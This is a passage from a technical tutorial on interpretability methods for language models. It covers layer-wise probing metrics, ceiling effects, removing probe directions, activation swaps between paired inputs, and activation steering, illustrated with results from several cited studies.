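The expected layer is $0.65/0.35 \approx 1.86$, close to the largest rise. If accuracy at layer 4 were 0.75 instead, the last gain would be −0.10, both sums would be 0.25, and the expected layer would drop to 1.0. The rise would still happen at the same layer, but the fall at the end would move the expected layer almost a whole layer earlier. If the last accuracy were 0.60, the expected layer would be −3.5.

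The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

$$E = L - \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}(S_\ell - S_0)}{S_L - S_0}$$

The final score sets the denominator, so a late fall in accuracy makes the fraction larger and pulls $E$ towards the input. This can make $E$ badly misleading for real curves. In Qiao and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrid, the large rises in accuracy are in blocks 12 and 14, but the expected layer is about 4.6 when the state after block 1 is the starting point. The probe is still close to chance at that depth.

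Tenney and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using *cumulative* probes. Their probe for layer $\ell$ reads a weighted average of layers 0 to $\ell$. It can give almost no weight to a new layer that is worse, so apart from fitting errors, the scores can't fall. Replacing each accuracy in the Mamba-2 curve with the highest accuracy up to that layer roughly imitates this and moves the expected layer to 12.1.

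With these methods, Tenney and colleagues found that part of speech and grammatical structure tended to come earlier in BERT than tasks such as coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). They compared this order to the stages of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence for the proposed ordering by layer and found it inconclusive. Niu and colleagues built a probe that also takes account of token position, training round and random seed, and found stronger regularities than that ordering. A single average also can't show how widely a property is spread across layers. For example, equal gains at layers 2 and 22 give an expected layer of 12, even though there was no gain at layer 12.

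Across Li and Subramani's 25 models, word identity was most readable in the earliest layers, which fits the idea of an ordering, but inflection was not concentrated at any particular depth. The expected layer also means little when a curve is flat. For example, accuracies of 0.95, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96 give an expected layer of 3 solely because of one-point fluctuations. If a curve falls throughout, as it does for lemmas, the formula gives the average depth at which accuracy is lost.

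Rankings of properties by depth can also depend on preprocessing. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes on four models to sort 215 prompts into 16 task categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others, and accuracy dropped late in Mistral-7B. But the rankings from standardised activations correlated at only 0.287 with those from raw activations, and at 0.101 with those from vectors scaled to equal length. With 16 categories, correlations that low are compatible with no agreement. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category belongs to the early, middle or late part of the model. With about 13 prompts per category, the data could not support much more detail.

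### Flat at the ceiling

When every probe is nearly perfect, the curve can't be used to rank layers. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, had this problem with OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. Each probe had to distinguish a Python element, such as the *for* that begins a loop, from the same word in another role, for example inside a comment.

Across 164 such elements, median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained model, 0.998 (one error in 500 test sentences) after about 4 billion tokens of training, and 0.999 after both 84 billion and 2 trillion. At each of the three trained checkpoints, at least 145 of the elements reached 0.99. Wilam's probes read a single layer, so the study contains no accuracy curve over depth, but scores this high leave almost no room for accuracy to rise at other layers.

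The task may also have been easier than it looks, because a probe that only detects whether a word is code or part of a comment could succeed on many of the 164 elements without recognising any specific one. Training a probe on *for* and testing it on *while* would show how much of what the probe detects is common to both.

One remedy is to measure each example's margin, which is its distance from the boundary. Wilam's median margin was 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three checkpoints, so it changed even though accuracy didn't. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead adds random noise to the activations and finds the smallest amount that brings the probe's accuracy below 60%. A low value means the representation is *fragile*.

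For a linear probe, these two remedies measure nearly the same thing. Let $m_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the boundary, counted as negative if the probe gets it wrong. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate moves the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with that same standard deviation, so the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

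If every example is at distance $m$, accuracy falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $4m$. The critical noise level therefore summarizes the margins, and anything that distorts one also distorts the other.

The scale of the activations distorts both. Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, on pairs such as *She betrayed the woman* and *She greeted the woman*. Average accuracy reached about 0.95 after 4,000 training steps and stayed there. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated about 7 times as much noise as the early ones, but their activations were also about 8 times as large. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled every layer to the same average size, the ratio fell to about 2. Even the remaining difference may not reflect the property being probed, because each noise level tested was roughly 3 times the last and the layers also differ in how their coordinates vary together.

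Margins also depend on the penalty, because a weaker penalty lets the weights grow, and every score grows with them. Dividing the scores by the length of $w$ turns them into distances from the boundary, but the penalty still affects the boundary.

Another remedy is the online code, which can distinguish two layers with equal final accuracy if the probe needs fewer examples to learn the property from one layer than from the other.

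Another approach is to choose labels that are harder to tell apart, though this doesn't always help. When Wilam compared two roles of the same word, such as the *for* of a loop and the *for* of a list comprehension, probe accuracy reached the ceiling again. Reblitz-Richardson had more success with pairs like *She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother* and the same sentence with *humiliate* in place of *protect*, where the moral judgement depends on combining the verb with the motive. Average accuracy settled at about 0.77 instead of 0.95, and the curve now peaked in layers 8 to 10 of 16.

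A harder contrast is a different task, so its accuracy peak doesn't show where the model represents the easier one. Probes might also still get the answer from individual words. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of four sentence types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the words that decide the answer with the others. On the fully trained model, the probes averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a classifier using only word counts.

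## Checking whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can encode information it never needed for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by holding a property constant during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task, and another on the same number of unrestricted pairs. Then they trained a probe for tense on each network's sentence vectors.

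| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, property varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Subject number | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Object number | 75.5% | 76.1% |

Chance is 50%. The figures are for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, and the study included no transformers.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied in training. The sorting by tense also matched the standard labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a synthetic experiment where the network compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter *c* at a later position in half of the strings, chosen at random, and probes still detected it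 well above chance.

Information persists in a transformer's residual stream, which is another reason a probe can still read it when the model doesn't need it. To test whether the six-block model uses the subject's number at *blamed*, the researcher can edit the activations and measure the change in the *margin*, the model's score for *themselves* minus its score for *himself* as the next word.

### Removing one direction

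The simplest edit deletes the probe's direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (\hat{w}\cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

Now $\hat{w}\cdot h' = 0$ for every sentence, so the old probe makes the same prediction for all of them. The model then continues its forward pass from $h'$.

This edit can go wrong in two ways. First, a probe trained on standardised activations has weights $w_j$ for coordinates divided by their standard deviations $\sigma_j$, so its direction in the raw stream is $w_j/\sigma_j$. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary, so the stream may hardly change along this direction. Removing it would then do little, whatever the model uses. Second, the edit sets the value along $\hat{w}$ to zero. If that value is normally about 50, give or take 1, every vector moves far outside its usual range.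 Setting the value to its average instead removes the differences between sentences without this shift.

Even an edit that looks harmless may damage the model, so the researcher needs to compare it with removing random directions. A random direction of length 1 may be an unfair comparison, because the stream may vary much less along it than along the probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* therefore draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to that of the probe's direction.

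The paper trained small four-layer models on tasks that include parity (whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones) and bracket matching (how many brackets are currently open). An appendix gives these drops in the transformers' task accuracy:

| Task | Probe's direction removed | Matched random direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 32.3% | less than 0.001% |
| Bracket matching | 64.5% | less than 0.001% |

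The main text gives much smaller drops, between 0 and 4.9% for parity and close to a third for bracket matching. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though matched random directions cause almost no drop in either account.

The paper's central argument doesn't depend on these sizes. Removing the direction disabled the original probe, but a new probe trained on the edited activations could still read the property. For the bracket-matching transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and with the new probe after it. Across all the architectures and three tasks, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs.

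A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the stream stores the label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. The model fails the task if its later layers read only the first coordinate, but its output doesn't change if they read only the second. The label is still in the stream in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do the task without it.

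*Refit the Probe* correctly concludes that removing one direction is not a test of necessity. A drop of zero after the removal shows very little, but a large drop that matched random directions don't cause is still evidence of use, because the output must then depend on a direction related to the property.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports such a null result for a probe that predicts which of two options Gemma-3-27B-IT prefers. Removing the probe's direction changed 1 to 2% of the choices, while removing random directions at the same layers changed 4 to 25%. The random directions matched the probe's only in length. A random direction overlaps slightly with every coordinate, including any with massive activations, so removing it may have altered the residual stream much more than removing the probe's direction did.

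### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

*Iterative nullspace projection* repeats the edit. The researcher trains a probe, removes its directions, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats the baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

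| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
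| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%, because it could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, accuracy was 57%. Removing coarse part of speech then lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that probes find easily but the model doesn't need in its last layer. Removing them there doesn't hurt the model's performance. The evidence for grammatical relations is much less clear than the fall to 7.1% suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors hurts performance nearly as much.

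Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of removal ($p = 0.87$). Recalculating the rank correlation from the table gives −0.09. However, the more directions they removed for a property, the more word accuracy dropped, without exception, so this comparison partly measures how much of the vector they deleted. Using the gap between the table's last two columns instead gives a correlation of 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. The study shows that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when removing that property has no effect, but it can't establish how closely probe accuracy and the effect of removal are related in general.

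Removing many directions may also delete other properties that correlate with the target. To check this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the true label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also deleted other information.

*Refit the Probe* used the same procedure on its small transformers, whose vectors have 128 coordinates. Each drop below is a fraction of the model's accuracy above chance, so a drop of 1 means the model fell to chance.

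| Task | Directions removed | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 32 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Parity | about 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Bracket matching | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Bracket matching | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

These results are much stronger evidence that the models rely on the information the probes find. For bracket matching, the fair comparison is with 32 directions deleted, because deleting 100 of the 128 does great damage whichever ones are chosen. The removal was still incomplete, since new probes averaged 66% on parity (chance is 50%) and 31% on bracket matching (chance is 9%).

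One run of a different architecture, Mamba, had the opposite outcome on parity. Removing 23 directions lowered the accuracy of new probes to 51.4%, but the model still solved the task, so it evidently didn't need a linearly readable copy at that layer.

The removal also has to work on new examples. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), deleting 3 directions out of 4,096 cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the examples used to find those directions. On a separate split, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, because the directions had fitted peculiarities of the first sample.

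Finally, linear removal leaves nonlinear information intact. In the earlier XOR example, the procedure applied to the mid state would stop before removing anything, and the MLP could still use both bits.

### Swapping a state between paired inputs

Instead of deleting information, a researcher can replace it with the corresponding information from another input. She runs the singular and plural versions of a sentence, saves the plural state at *blamed*, and inserts it at the same read point in the singular run. The effect of the swap is

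$$\Delta = \text{margin after the swap} - \text{margin of the singular run}$$

Every inserted vector is one that the model really produces, although its combination with the rest of the singular run may be unusual.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, made such swaps inside individual blocks of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers questions about images. They used 197 pairs of images that differ in a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three. The model usually gave the familiar count for both. They replaced the original image's state at the last token of the question with the edited image's state, and measured how far the margin moved towards the edited count.

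| Layer | Swap before attention | Swap between attention and MLP | Swap after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| 28 | 0.223 | 0.231 | 0.232 |

The gain across attention in layer 27 was 0.160 (95% interval 0.096 to 0.233), the only one of nine gains to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Swapping after the last layer produced an effect of 0.301, so the layer 27 gain is about half the full effect. Even the full effect is small, multiplying the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by about 1.35.

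Comparing swaps made before and after attention is a good test of whether information moved between positions. If the swap comes before attention, the last token still attends to the original image's tokens, while a swap after attention includes what attention fetched from the edited image. The later swap's gain over the earlier one measures the effect of that fetched content. If attention had only changed the form of information already at the last token, the earlier swap would have worked about as well.

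However, the comparison across the MLP can't test anything, because the MLP reads only the mid state at its own position. When that state comes from the edited image, the MLP computes the same update as it did for that image, so the post state is identical to the one the later swap inserts. In exact arithmetic, the last two columns must be equal in every row, so the small differences are presumably rounding errors. Zhou and colleagues present the gain of −0.003 as a measurement, but it would be near zero even if the MLP did all the important computation.

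To test an MLP, the researcher can swap its update alone. With $m$ for the mid state and $u$ for the MLP's update, she inserts

$$m_{\text{singular}} + u_{\text{plural}}$$

as the post state. If this moves the margin nearly as far as swapping the whole post state, the later layers use what the MLP wrote. She can also insert $m_{\text{plural}} + u_{\text{singular}}$ to see how much the mid state does by itself. The model never produces these mixed vectors on its own, so she should check that other predictions stay sensible.

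She would investigate the jump from 61% to 84% in block 3 of the invented model by swapping the pre and mid states at *blamed* and testing the difference over sentence pairs. A clear gain would confirm that attention brought in something that affects the pronoun. She would investigate the rise from 87% to 93% across the MLP of block 4 by swapping the update. A quick way to check the code is to insert a state into the run it came from, which should change nothing.

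In Zhou and colleagues' study, the accuracy of nonlinear probes for the count rose sharply after layer 16, but swaps had little effect before layers 21 to 23, and their effect jumped only at layer 27. The model may still have used the earlier information, because after an early swap, later attention sublayers can read the original image again and outweigh the inserted state.

A swap also transfers everything that differs between the two inputs at that position. The researcher can restrict the swap to the probe's direction by replacing only the value of $\hat{w}\cdot h$. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work showing that such partial swaps can also give misleading results, because they may change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

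| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the probe's direction does far more damage than matched random directions | The output depends on that direction | Whether the model could do without the property |
| Removing the probe's direction changes nothing, but a new probe still works | Very little | Whether the model uses another copy |
| Removing directions until new probes fail does far more damage than random ones | The model relies on something in those directions | Whether that is the property or a correlate |
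| Removing directions until new probes fail changes nothing | The model needs no linearly readable copy at this read point | Whether it uses a nonlinear copy, or one elsewhere |
| Swapping a state moves the output | The state contains a difference that affects the output | Which difference matters |
| Swapping a state changes nothing | This state alone can't change the output | Whether the information matters together with other positions |

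### Why one edit changes every later update

Because the residual stream is a sum, one might expect a vector $v$ added at one depth to reach the output unchanged. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt explains why it doesn't. After the edit, every later sublayer receives a different input and computes a different update. If $u_k$ are the original later updates and $u'_k$ the new ones, the final state is

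$$h'_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{final}} + v + \sum_k (u'_k - u_k)$$

The last term isn't a simple function of $v$, because both the norm and the MLP are nonlinear. Suppose the stream holds $(1, 1)$ and the edit adds $(0, 6)$, making it $(1, 7)$. RMSNorm divides by 5, so the next sublayer receives $(0.2, 1.4)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. The first coordinate has shrunk to a fifth, although the edit changed only the second. Later tokens can also attend to the changed vector, which spreads the effect to other positions.

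Later updates can amplify or undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) *steered* a model, which means adding a direction to its stream to change its behaviour. It used probe weights as the directions and added them at layer 9 because probes for all the topics worked well there. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared after a few layers, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

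Information removed at one layer can also reappear at later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Later blocks probably rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces that the removal had left. The researcher should therefore train new probes at later read points as well as at the edited one.

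### The best layer to read and the best layer to edit

Probe accuracy depends on how readable the property is at a given depth, while the effect of an edit also depends on how much later computation can act on it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering multimodal models worked best at layers before probe accuracy levelled off. It proposes that the effect of steering grows with the product of how much information is already present and how much later layers can still amplify it. This rule identified the best steering layer exactly in a Qwen model and to within one layer in Phi-4, but not in MiniCPM, so it is only a rough guide.

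Elazar and colleagues found a larger gap between the layers where probes could read a property and the layers where removing it mattered when the word BERT had to predict was hidden. Removing part of speech hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries hurt prediction most in the middle layers.

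*Refit the Probe* reports a similar gap for bracket matching in two fine-tuned Pythia models. In the smaller model, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11 (98.8%), while removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7 (a relative drop of 30%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across seeds). But accuracy was already near its ceiling from layer 6 onwards. Under the paper's rule for near-ties, the best layer falls between 6 and 10, depending on the seed. Much of the apparent gap in this model therefore comes from how one picks the best layer.

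The direction matters as much as the layer. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tried several directions of equal length at layer 45 of Llama-3.1-70B to make the model use a tool less often. A probe separated the two classes perfectly, but steering with its direction left average tool use at 1.235. Steering with the difference between the class means reduced it to 0.235. Steering with the direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels gave 1.755.

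One likely reason is that a good probe subtracts irrelevant variation. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is $y + n$ and the second is $n$. The probe $(1, -1)$ recovers $y$ exactly, but changing $y$ moves the stream along $(1, 0)$, the difference between the class means. Steering along $(1, -1)$ also changes $n$, which may cancel some of the intended effect or disturb something else.

The difference between the means isn't always the better steering direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), it gave the best linear separation at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of conflicting instructions, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes' weights worked better.
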